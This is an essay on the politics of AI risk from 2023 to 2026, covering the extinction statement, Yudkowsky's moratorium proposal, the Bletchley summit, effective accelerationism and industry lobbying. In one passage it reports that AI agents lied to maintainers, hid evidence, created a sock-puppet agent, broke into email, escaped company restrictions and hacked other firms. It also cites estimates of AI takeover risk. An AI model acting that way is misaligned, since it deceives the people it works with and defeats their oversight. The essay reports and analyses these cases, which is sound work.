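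Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. So did professors at Chinese universities, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the signatories a "historic coalition" and added that the harms AI was already causing also needed attention. The signatories more clearly spanned professions and countries than American political parties, and the press release did not highlight any American politician.

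The sentence drew wide agreement but committed its signers to nothing. People who wanted to halt AI could sign it alongside people who wanted to build AI first because they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

### Yudkowsky's article in Time

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought even the pause letter asked for far too little. In an article for Time on 29 March 2023, he argued that learning to control superhuman AI could easily take 30 years, and that a mistake on the first attempt would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would track every advanced chip sold and lower the legal limit on computing power as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wrote, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue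 datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

Within two days, the article came up at a White House press briefing. Peter Doocy of Fox News, a conservative network, quoted Yudkowsky's warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked Biden's press secretary whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and others in the room chuckled, according to *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023). "It sounds crazy, but is it?" Doocy replied. She answered that the administration already had a comprehensive blueprint.

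Opponents made more use of the airstrike proposal than of the rest of the article. That June, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that believers in "killer AI" were arguing for restrictions that went "all the way up to military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". Yudkowsky had already objected to similar readings. He wrote that he was not proposing that anyone use nuclear weapons first, only that governments should not back down from a conventional strike because a nuclear power threatened to retaliate. He wanted them to announce this in advance because he thought unclear threats had helped to start both world wars. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent, though he conceded that most arms treaties bind only the countries that sign them.

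Andreessen's phrase blurred the difference between risking a nuclear war and wanting one. But the proposal was real, and it was extreme. It makes sense to someone nearly certain that everyone will otherwise die, but someone who puts the chance at 10% could reasonably think it isn't worth a higher risk of nuclear war. Most people who feared AI had proposed nothing like it, yet the passage was vivid enough to stand for all of them. Even Semafor's neutral guide to the factions mentioned Musk's support for a six-month pause and Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal in consecutive sentences.

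### Answers to the charge of hype

The philosopher Huw Price, who had replied to Nature's editorial with Connelly in 2023, developed his argument in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), which is mainly about who should carry the burden of proof. Doctors in an emergency room investigate many harmless chest pains because missing one heart attack could kill a patient. Criminal courts do the reverse, and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. If a wrong reassurance about AI could end every human life, Price argues, then the people who want to set the danger aside have much more to prove than the people who want to look into it.

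He answers the comparison with Pascal's wager by saying that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Those estimates are rough, and experts dispute them, but he thinks risk managers often have nothing better to work with. He also objects to the editors' suggestion that the warnings were a magician's trick to draw attention away from the real issues. He writes that people who dislike a warning often attack the character of whoever gives it, and that a well-run institution ignores such attacks unless they bear on the person's credibility.

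Price's principle shows that the danger deserves investigation. It doesn't show which policy would reduce it, and funding research should require much less evidence than bombing a data centre. His exception for credibility also supports the critics more than he acknowledges, since it is fair to ask about an expert's motives when the expert runs an AI company.

Häggström had planned to describe the AI ethics and AI safety communities as telling each other to be quiet, but after going through the literature he concluded that such demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The safety researchers he knew rarely minded the work of ethicists, only the insistence that talk of catastrophe was harmful and should stop. He did not count cases, and he says openly that his sympathies are mostly with the safety side. One example that is easy to check is his complaint about how Gebru and Torres quoted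 Hinton. Hinton had said that machines replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström complains that they quoted the comparison and cut off those last words.

His essay is less persuasive when he guesses at his opponents' psychology. He suggests that many AI ethicists lean towards identity politics and therefore struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill the privileged and the marginalised alike. Some may, but he is explaining their view about technology by their politics. That is likely to turn an expert disagreement into a political one, which is at odds with his plea for unity.

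Häggström's plea is sensible. He regards AI ethics and AI safety as natural allies against the accelerationists, for a reason he takes from the blogger Scott Alexander. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, users were already tricking it into producing drug recipes and racist abuse that OpenAI had tried to prevent. Alexander wrote that people who wanted less racist AI now and people who feared killer machines later had the same problem, which was that "the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs".

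### Whether companies gained from the warnings

The critics' suspicion fits some of the people who gave warnings much better than others. Hinton and Bengio had spent decades developing neural networks, and they were now telling the public that this work might end in disaster. They could still be wrong, since scientists can overrate the power of their own inventions. But it is hard to see what commercial interest either man was serving, and Hinton had left Google before he signed the statement.

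The company heads, however, signed a sentence that required nothing of them, after not signing a letter that would have stopped their most important work for six months. Häggström, who is sympathetic to AI safety, says that they give it "at least lip service" while racing ahead. Someone who believed that executives wanted the glamour of a dangerous technology without the restrictions would have predicted this.

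Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, which is strange if it was good advertising, since Meta competed for the same engineers and investors. Nature's editors had also argued that fear of an all-powerful machine weakens the case for regulation. In the following months, Biden ordered developers to report on their most powerful models and Britain gathered governments to discuss the danger. These steps were modest, and the large companies may have found them acceptable, but governments were doing more about AI than before the warnings. It is hard to establish whether the warnings also brought in investment, because ChatGPT's success would have attracted a great deal of money anyway.

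### The Bletchley Park summit

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the opening day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). They recognised that the most advanced AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern. The United States and China both signed, which brought two rival powers close to the view of people who had argued that the danger was everyone's problem.

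Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, told reporters that the "world's greatest AI powers" now agreed on the urgency of understanding the risks, according to the Institute of Export & International Trade. The governments promised to cooperate and share information, but they set no limit on what any company could build. Some observers wanted something more specific, according to ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*. The summit had two longer-lasting results: governments planned further meetings in South Korea and France, and Britain announced an AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models.

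Before the summit began, more than 100 trade unions, rights organisations and researchers wrote to Sunak to object that it was a closed event, dominated by large technology companies and preoccupied with remote dangers. They said it had hardly any place for the workers and communities AI already affected, for whom the risk was being fired by an algorithm or unfairly refused a loan. Chambers lists executives from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI among the attendees, so the complaint about access had some basis.

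Vice President Kamala Harris, a Democrat, took up part of this criticism in London on the summit's first day. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. She wanted governments to address the full range of harms, including catastrophic ones. But a British Conservative and an American Democrat were stressing different parts of the problem, even though their governments had signed the same declaration.

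### The Hinton Lectures and the evidence of 2026

Three years later the warnings had become much more urgent. The second annual Hinton Lectures, held in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, covered alignment, oversight and governance (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*, 2026). The lecturer, Paul Christiano, who had moved from OpenAI to independent research and government work on AI safety, began by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that people could no more stop them than one citizen could stop the American military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported that he put the chance over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies developed AI as fast as possible.

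Hinton told the audience that he and his colleagues had assumed throughout their careers that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thought that such systems were closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to control them. He compared human oversight of them to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult". According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), both men also regarded reinforcement learning from human feedback as a temporary fix. This method, which Christiano had helped to invent, is the standard way to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Both men warned that it rewards a system for a high score, which is not the same as making it pursue the goals people intended.

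Christiano had also recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A week after his first lecture, he said on a podcast that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now". His immediate reason was the risk of theft, since unsophisticated intruders had recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought adequate security would take months to build, possibly a year. He was speaking as a private citizen, not stating OpenAI's policy, and admitted that few people shared his view, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His proposal was hard to mistake for marketing, since it would have halted much of the company's most valuable research.

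His percentages are judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. Some of the earlier warnings have firmer evidence behind them. People who said in 2023 that capabilities would rise quickly were right, and Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

The warning about deception has also held up. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the people who maintained the code blocked it, the agent lied to them, hid the evidence and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for its request. It also broke into a maintainer's email. The agent had an ordinary task and no assigned goal of seizing power, but lying and gaining access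 were useful steps towards finishing that task, much as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

A more worrying case began at OpenAI in May. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a one-year retrospective on the book of the same name, recount that AI agents escaped their restrictions inside the company, reached the internet and by July were hacking other firms. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July. In August, an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, showed that the incident was much worse than the first announcements had implied. People noticed and intervened, as Richards and colleagues had said they would, but they were late, and the public found out even later.

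None of this confirms that AI will cause human extinction, or that people won't survive the first serious failure. There have now been several failures, and people have survived and studied them. Yudkowsky would reply that these systems were much weaker than the ones he fears. That is true, but it also means his central prediction remains untested.

The book was a bestseller, and its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg, a liberal television host, to Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. Brad Sherman, a Democrat, held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. People could fear AI whether they were on the left or the right. But Goldberg and Bannon could both admire the book without agreeing on a law, and by then the parties' leaders were fighting over whether states should be allowed to pass any AI laws.

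## The case that AI warnings were a panic that served regulators and large companies

Accelerationists see technology as the main reason most people are no longer poor, so they think anything that slows AI leads to deaths and lost wealth, even if nobody can identify the people harmed. They point out that people have panicked over many earlier inventions and been wrong. They expect AI rules to protect the companies that can afford the most lawyers, and they expect China to keep developing AI whatever the United States does.

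Marc Andreessen made this case most prominently. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups. He published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

### Growth, delay and past panics

Andreessen begins by observing that more intelligent people do better at almost everything, from science to settling quarrels. He argues that AI could extend that advantage to everyone by giving each child a tutor and each scientist a collaborator. He credits human intelligence with raising living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. That figure is far too high for average income, which economic historians think has risen roughly fifteenfold since 1820, but few people would dispute that living standards have risen.

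Marc Andreessen offered better evidence in October 2023 in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create. Nearly all the rest goes to the public, largely through lower prices. If AI follows this pattern, the public would lose much more from a delay than AI companies would.

Andreessen also wrote that slowing AI would kill people, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Calling them murder is absurd, but his point about delay is serious. People blame a regulator for approving a drug that kills patients, but seldom for approving a good drug three years late, even though patients may die waiting for it.

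The same reasoning can justify a delay, however. Suppose AI would save 10 million lives a year, about a sixth of all deaths. If it arrived a year late, 10 million people would die who could have been saved. But the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points (10 million divided by the world's population of about 8 billion). So the disagreement is about whether a delay would make anyone safer. An accelerationist can argue that researchers would learn little during a pause, or that a less careful country would take the lead.

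Andreessen goes further and denies that there is any such danger. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", because evolution did not shape software to fight for survival. He says AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also complains that believers in the danger offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. That complaint was fair in 2023. But in 2026 an AI agent lied to programmers to finish an ordinary task, so AI does not have to be alive to deceive people.

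Andreessen argues that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off moral panics, in which people inflate a concern into hysteria. He concedes that a panic can start from a legitimate worry, and that many useful technologies have also done harm. But his examples are selective, and past false alarms don't show whether a new warning is false. Alan Jacobs, who wrote critical notes in the margins of *Why AI Will Save the World*, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, why Andreessen leaves them out. In 1925, for example, public-health experts correctly warned that leaded petrol would poison the public.

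On jobs, Andreessen makes the standard economic argument that when machines make a product more cheaply, customers can spend the money they save on other things, and this new demand creates new work. He notes that predictions of mass unemployment in the 2000s and 2010s failed, and that by 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. This is good evidence about machines that replace some human skills, but weaker evidence about a machine that could also do the new jobs.

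Andreessen does accept one danger, that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI. He proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. He worries most that China's government, which he says wants to use AI to control its population, will dominate the technology. He therefore wants large companies and start-ups to build AI as fast as they can, and he opposes any restrictions on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Leaving those models unrestricted conflicts with his aim of preventing Chinese dominance, because China can download them too.

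### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's account of why people call for AI rules comes from an idea that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983. Prohibition, the ban on selling alcohol in the United States in the 1920s, benefited two groups that had nothing else in common. Devout Christians, many of them Baptists, had campaigned for it because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made fortunes because the law had closed their legal competitors.

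In Andreessen's version, the Baptists of AI are people who truly believe that it may destroy humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few AI companies and kept start-ups and open-source developers out. He adds that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI.

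Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to end the problem of "too big to fail" banks, but he says the big banks took over the law and grew much larger. Their growth doesn't show that the law caused it, or that a crisis would have been less likely without the law.

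The Baptists-and-bootleggers model helps show who gains from a rule, but it can't settle whether the rule is needed. Andreessen half admits this when he writes that the bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". If the Baptists are right about AI, it would be more sensible to write a rule that doesn't favour large companies than to have no rule.

The model also applies to Andreessen, since people can profit whether or not governments restrict a product. Jacobs points out that Andreessen accuses researchers of being paid to worry but never mentions that he gets richer if AI succeeds.

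### Existential risk and tech ethics on one list of enemies

Andreessen wrote in the manifesto that a "mass demoralization campaign" had attacked technology for six decades under many names, including "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "sustainability" and "social responsibility". He said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, though he also described the people who held those ideas as resentful and bitter.

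Andreessen saw Gebru and Yudkowsky as being on the same side, which would have surprised them both. Their differences hardly mattered to him because both wanted to restrict what companies could build.

He had already linked the two in June, when he summarized the second worry as "If the murder robots don't get us, the hate speech and misinformation will." He had watched governments and activists press social media companies to remove more and more content, and he expected the same people to decide what AI could say. He called them "thought police" and "partisan social engineers", and said they belonged to America's coastal elites.

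This passage probably did more to make AI a party issue than anything he wrote about growth. Republicans already believed that technology companies censored conservatives, and someone with no opinion about superintelligence could now see AI safety as the next stage of that fight. The manifesto itself, though, describes techno-optimism as a material philosophy whose followers may be left wing or right wing. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, was also listening to Andreessen at the time and had invited him to an expert forum on AI, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023).

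### Effective accelerationism, from joke to identity

The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints", and two of the first three are anonymous Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. They belonged to founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose name parodies effective altruism. Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022 and later admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis.

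The theory behind the joke appears in beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He argues that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. He regards life, evolution and intelligence as increasingly effective ways of doing this, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that does it for a whole civilisation. In his view, central planners understand too little of such a complicated system to steer it. Markets do better because they try many things at once, and he thinks regulation slows progress by reducing that variety. He concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along. He has no particular attachment to biological life, and expects intelligence to move into machines before it spreads to the stars.

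One reader answered with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. The reader was right, because the physics, even if correct, can only describe what tends to happen, not what anyone should want. The argument about markets and planners is much better and doesn't need the physics.

Few people joined the movement for its ideas about thermodynamics. Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. He said that friends who built powerful technologies were depressed because everyone told them they were bad. In *The Automation Race*, Roose quotes him as wanting "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, were among those who put "e/acc" in their online profiles. In November 2023 hundreds of people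 filled a San Francisco nightclub for a party called "Keep AI Open", where the musician Grimes played under a banner that read "Accelerate or Die". Forbes revealed Verdon's name a few weeks later, by which time he was running a company that made AI hardware.

E/acc's founders were less reckless than its name suggested. Both Beff Jezos and Bayeslord said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, which Bayeslord called "reliability engineering". E/acc also became an identity before it was aligned with a political party. In an informal Twitter poll, its followers split about evenly between left and right. The poll is weak evidence, but it fits Jezos's claim that the old culture war between left and right had given way to one between acceleration and "degrowth".

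### How "doomer" became an insult

The movement called its enemies "decels", short for decelerationists, and "doomers". By 2005 people on an internet forum about oil depletion were already using "doomer" for members who expected the world economy to collapse when the oil ran out. It was a description, sometimes a teasing one, and some members applied it to themselves. By 2018 the word had come to suggest a personality as well as a prediction, and users of the message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a hopeless young man in a dark beanie, smoking a cigarette.

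In AI, "doomer" first meant someone who thought disaster was likely. *some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the effective altruism forum, objected that the word sounded like "boomer", which young people used to dismiss the old, and that people rarely chose it for themselves. Some people who feared disaster kept the word anyway, because they felt "AI safety" had come to cover too many other concerns.

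Andreessen used "doomer" broadly. In his June essay, he applied it to people who fear extinction, people who worry about hate speech and people who expect AI to take jobs. He also wrote that AI safety experts and ethicists "are paid to be doomers". Because the word covered all these groups, calling someone a doomer no longer identified their beliefs and only expressed disagreement with them.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

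On 17 November 2023, eleven days after the nightclub party, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Within five days Altman had returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who fired him had left the board.

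The board explained so little about why it fired Altman that other people supplied a story, in which doomers had tried to stop AI and accelerationists had beaten them. OpenAI's structure and the directors' backgrounds made this story easy to tell. A non-profit board controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. Two of the four directors who voted to fire Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. A third, the scientist Ilya Sutskever, led the company's research on controlling superintelligence. Reuters reported that staff had warned the board in a letter about a powerful discovery, though a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

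Later evidence suggests that OpenAI's board fired Altman mainly because it had lost trust in him. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for about two days during the crisis and had called for slower AI development, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for OpenAI, found in March 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

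That May, Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the directors and misled them. She said that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that he had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had tried to push her off the board after she published a paper he disliked. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", much of it based on material from another executive, Mira Murati.

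Toner did complain, among other things, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. But a board can want accurate information without wanting to stop AI, and nobody has produced evidence that the directors fired Altman to slow AI down.

The simpler story, in which one camp defeated the other, lasted anyway and reached people who had never heard of either. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* credits the crisis with bringing the phrase "effective accelerationism" into the mainstream, and Altman's return gave the movement "a burst of momentum", according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*.

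### David Sacks, Anthropic and the White House

In July 2024 Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, announced that they were backing Trump. They said they would support any candidate who supported their "little tech" agenda for start-ups. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) treats that explanation as a cover for wanting access and power. Andreessen later said Biden's officials had told him in private meetings that they expected a few large companies to control AI under close government supervision. If his account is accurate, it would explain why fear of a government-approved cartel moved him towards Trump, whose party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order.

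Trump then brought the argument into government in December 2024, when he chose David Sacks, an investor and a host of the technology podcast *All-In*, as his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. According to Basu's *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026), Sacks helped build an AI policy that treated China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the main threat and aimed to remove regulatory barriers. This policy was close to the plan in Andreessen's June essay.

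Sacks's best-known attack on an AI company came in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay calling AI a "real and mysterious creature" and saying he was both optimistic and afraid. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. He also accused the company of setting itself up as an opponent of the Trump administration.

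Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that AI should be a matter of "policy over politics", and listed points on which Anthropic agreed with Trump, including much of the administration's AI plan. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Amodei noted that the law's main requirements don't apply to companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that hurting start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers.

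The exemption is a good answer to the claim that this law crushes start-ups, but Anthropic could still gain from rules that cost its large rivals more than they cost Anthropic. Sacks's claim, though, was about motive, and his evidence was mostly that Anthropic had warned of danger and supported rules, which a company that sincerely believed its warnings would also have done.

Sacks left his post after about a year but kept his influence as co-chair of the president's science council and as an outside adviser. In May 2026 the White House was worried enough about Anthropic's Mythos model that officials considered reviewing the most advanced models before release. Basu reports that Trump weakened the 90-day review plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI.

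By September 2026 the argument had hardened into an accusation of conspiracy. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and issued warnings that spread across Washington, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Sacks had also described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" and grouped it with climate change and the investigation of his links to Russia (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). In 2023 Andreessen had asked for a testable hypothesis, which people worried about AI could try to provide. They could not answer an accusation of conspiracy in the same way, because any new warning can be treated as part of the conspiracy.

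Sacks wanted product liability, rather than government approval of AI models, to discipline developers, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Product liability lets people sue a company whose product harms them. His position on liability was close to those of Gebru's group and the signatories of the pause letter. Liability works well for frauds and faulty products but badly for catastrophes, because a company can't compensate victims beyond what it can pay, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue.

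### Sceptics who did not share the politics

Some scientists thought the danger was overblown but did not join the movement. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that language models lacked a cat's understanding of the physical world. He also argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, not because they are intelligent. He expected engineers to design more capable machines with safe goals.

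LeCun agreed with Andreessen that the heads of the leading laboratories were using fear to get rules that would shut out open-source AI. He was also a frequent public critic of Trump. His employer, Meta, had an interest in the question because it was then giving away its models, but his scientific case doesn't depend on that. His low opinion of language models has held up as poorly as Bender's. He may still be right that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, but people who fear a takeover don't assume such a wish. They argue that an AI could seek power because power is useful for almost any goal.

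The psychologist Gary Marcus also doubted that language models could lead to human-level AI, but he signed the pause letter and asked the Senate for a new regulator because he thought unreliable systems needed more supervision. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* he called himself a techno-optimist but "not an Andreesen", and said that optimism meant working for a good future instead of declaring one inevitable. Knowing whether someone thinks AI is powerful is a poor guide to whether they want it regulated, and vice versa.

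### Which companies backed which rules

Andreessen advised readers to watch what people who build AI do and ignore what they say. That is a good way to test the capture argument. If large companies were using fear to obtain rules that protected them, they should have supported those rules when legislators wrote them.

| Proposal | Support from industry | Opposition from industry |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licences for the most capable models (2023) | OpenAI, Microsoft | IBM, Google |
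| SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risks (2024) | Elon Musk, owner of xAI; Anthropic, with reservations, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |
| SB 53, California's law on safety plans and incident reports (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI, Meta |

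The first row fits Andreessen's prediction well. Altman proposed licences to a Senate committee in May 2023, three weeks before Andreessen's essay, and a licence is what a bootlegger would want. But it remained a proposal, and when California's legislators wrote bills, OpenAI fought them, as did other large companies that could most easily have paid to comply. Time reported that OpenAI was already lobbying in 2023 to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. Most large companies behaved as though they wanted fewer rules, as large companies ordinarily do.

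The capture argument against Anthropic is strongest where the company's interests conflict with open-source AI. Companies that sell access to their own models lose customers when a rival gives a good one away. In July 2026 David Sacks said that treating Chinese open models as the product of stolen technology would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic didn't want the competition, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He gave the example of Cursor, an American coding company that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Restrictions on open models would probably help Anthropic commercially, but they might also keep dangerous abilities out of criminals' hands.

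By the same test, there are bootleggers on the other side too. Andreessen Horowitz fought SB 1047 while it was investing in AI companies, and it later helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who want strict AI rules. The firm may believe everything Andreessen wrote, but it also stands to make a great deal of money if he gets his way.

Some people who fear regulatory capture still support regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-wing New Republic, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no rules, but also warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI write them.

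## Whether researchers really formed two camps

Several researchers denied that the field was neatly split in two, though they accepted that people disagreed, sometimes bitterly. They rejected the accounts of journalists covering the quarrels of 2023, who often described two rival camps, and of Andreessen, who treated everyone who wanted to restrict AI companies as one group of enemies.

### The case against the binary

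The idea of two camps is older than ChatGPT. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, divided researchers into "presentists", who cared most about existing AI, and "futurists", who cared most about radically more powerful systems. A year later Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers and technologists" and proposed ways to connect them. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who discuss both papers, worried that such descriptions made hostility between the groups worse. People who think they belong to opposing sides may stop checking what the other side believes.

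Prunkl and Whittlestone doubted that researchers formed two camps, partly because the words "near-term" and "long-term" covered four different choices. They also noticed that people can take the same side for unrelated reasons. Three researchers might all study present harms but disagree about a great deal else. One might think people alive today should come first, another that nobody can usefully study machines that don't exist yet, and a third that today's problems are as serious as any that might follow.

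Dividing the field into two camps also leads researchers to overlook the long-term effects of current technology, such as a gradual change in what people expect to keep private. Prunkl and Whittlestone said most of their work was on such questions, because both supposed camps had neglected them.

Bristow and colleagues went further and described each camp's stereotype in order to challenge it. The deepest difference they found was over how likely it is that people will build AI they can't control. Safety researchers also tended to prioritize protecting as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers tended to prioritize helping those who were already worst off. But people's camp didn't reliably predict their views on many other questions, such as whether open models are dangerous or whether AI companies have too much power. Plenty of people fitted neither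 stereotype, including security specialists, open-source developers and many researchers outside the West.

This is a good argument against the stereotypes, but it doesn't show that there were no camps. People who fear uncontrollable AI can disagree about open models and still act as a camp if they share funders, forums and friends, just as members of a political party can disagree about many things. Bristow and colleagues also withheld some of their references, and the names of everyone who had helped them, because the topic was so sensitive. They would hardly have needed to do that if the conflict had been mostly a misunderstanding.

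### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

Researchers can work together without settling who is right. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) suggested that they use what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. One example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies supported. The method suits cases where people need to act soon and are unlikely to resolve their deeper disagreement in time.

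Two researchers can support the same rule requiring laboratories to be more careful about publishing their work, even if they fear different harms. One might fear that criminals will use a new language model for fraud, and the other that open publication will become a habit and a laboratory will one day release something far more dangerous. They can agree on the rule without discussing superintelligence. Stix and Maas thought military AI and disinformation offered similar opportunities for agreement.

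They also acknowledged that such an agreement has drawbacks. It may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends, and it may end an argument that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result would be an agreement on words such as "responsible AI development", which commit nobody to anything. The one-sentence statement on extinction had some of this weakness.

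Stix and Maas feared that a perceived split could become a real one. They cited nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 between the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley left people with a crude picture of a divided field.

### Bender's objection to the word "schism"

Emily Bender objected to the two-camp story for nearly the opposite reason. In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop excerpted, she wrote that two journalists had recently asked her about the "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. She called the word "ahistorical" because it implied a past unity that had never existed. She also refused to call it a debate between two sides. In her view, one group was making a lot of noise about fears based on fantasies, while the other was studying actual harm.

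The history mostly supports Bender about the word, because the two fields began with different people and different worries. But groups with separate origins can still become rivals once they want the attention of the same journalists and legislators. Her objection also doesn't show that the camps are imaginary, since she thought people understated the distance between the two groups, while Bristow and colleagues thought people exaggerated it. Bristow and colleagues acknowledged that some researchers reject attempts to bridge the divide, but believed, without survey evidence, that these were a minority.

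### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Beck Miller also used the word "schism", and in December 2025 they tried to measure the split. Their data begin in 2020, so the study can't show whether the two were ever a single field. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues in machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and AI security. They searched these for 114 keywords associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics, then had a language model discard papers that weren't mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

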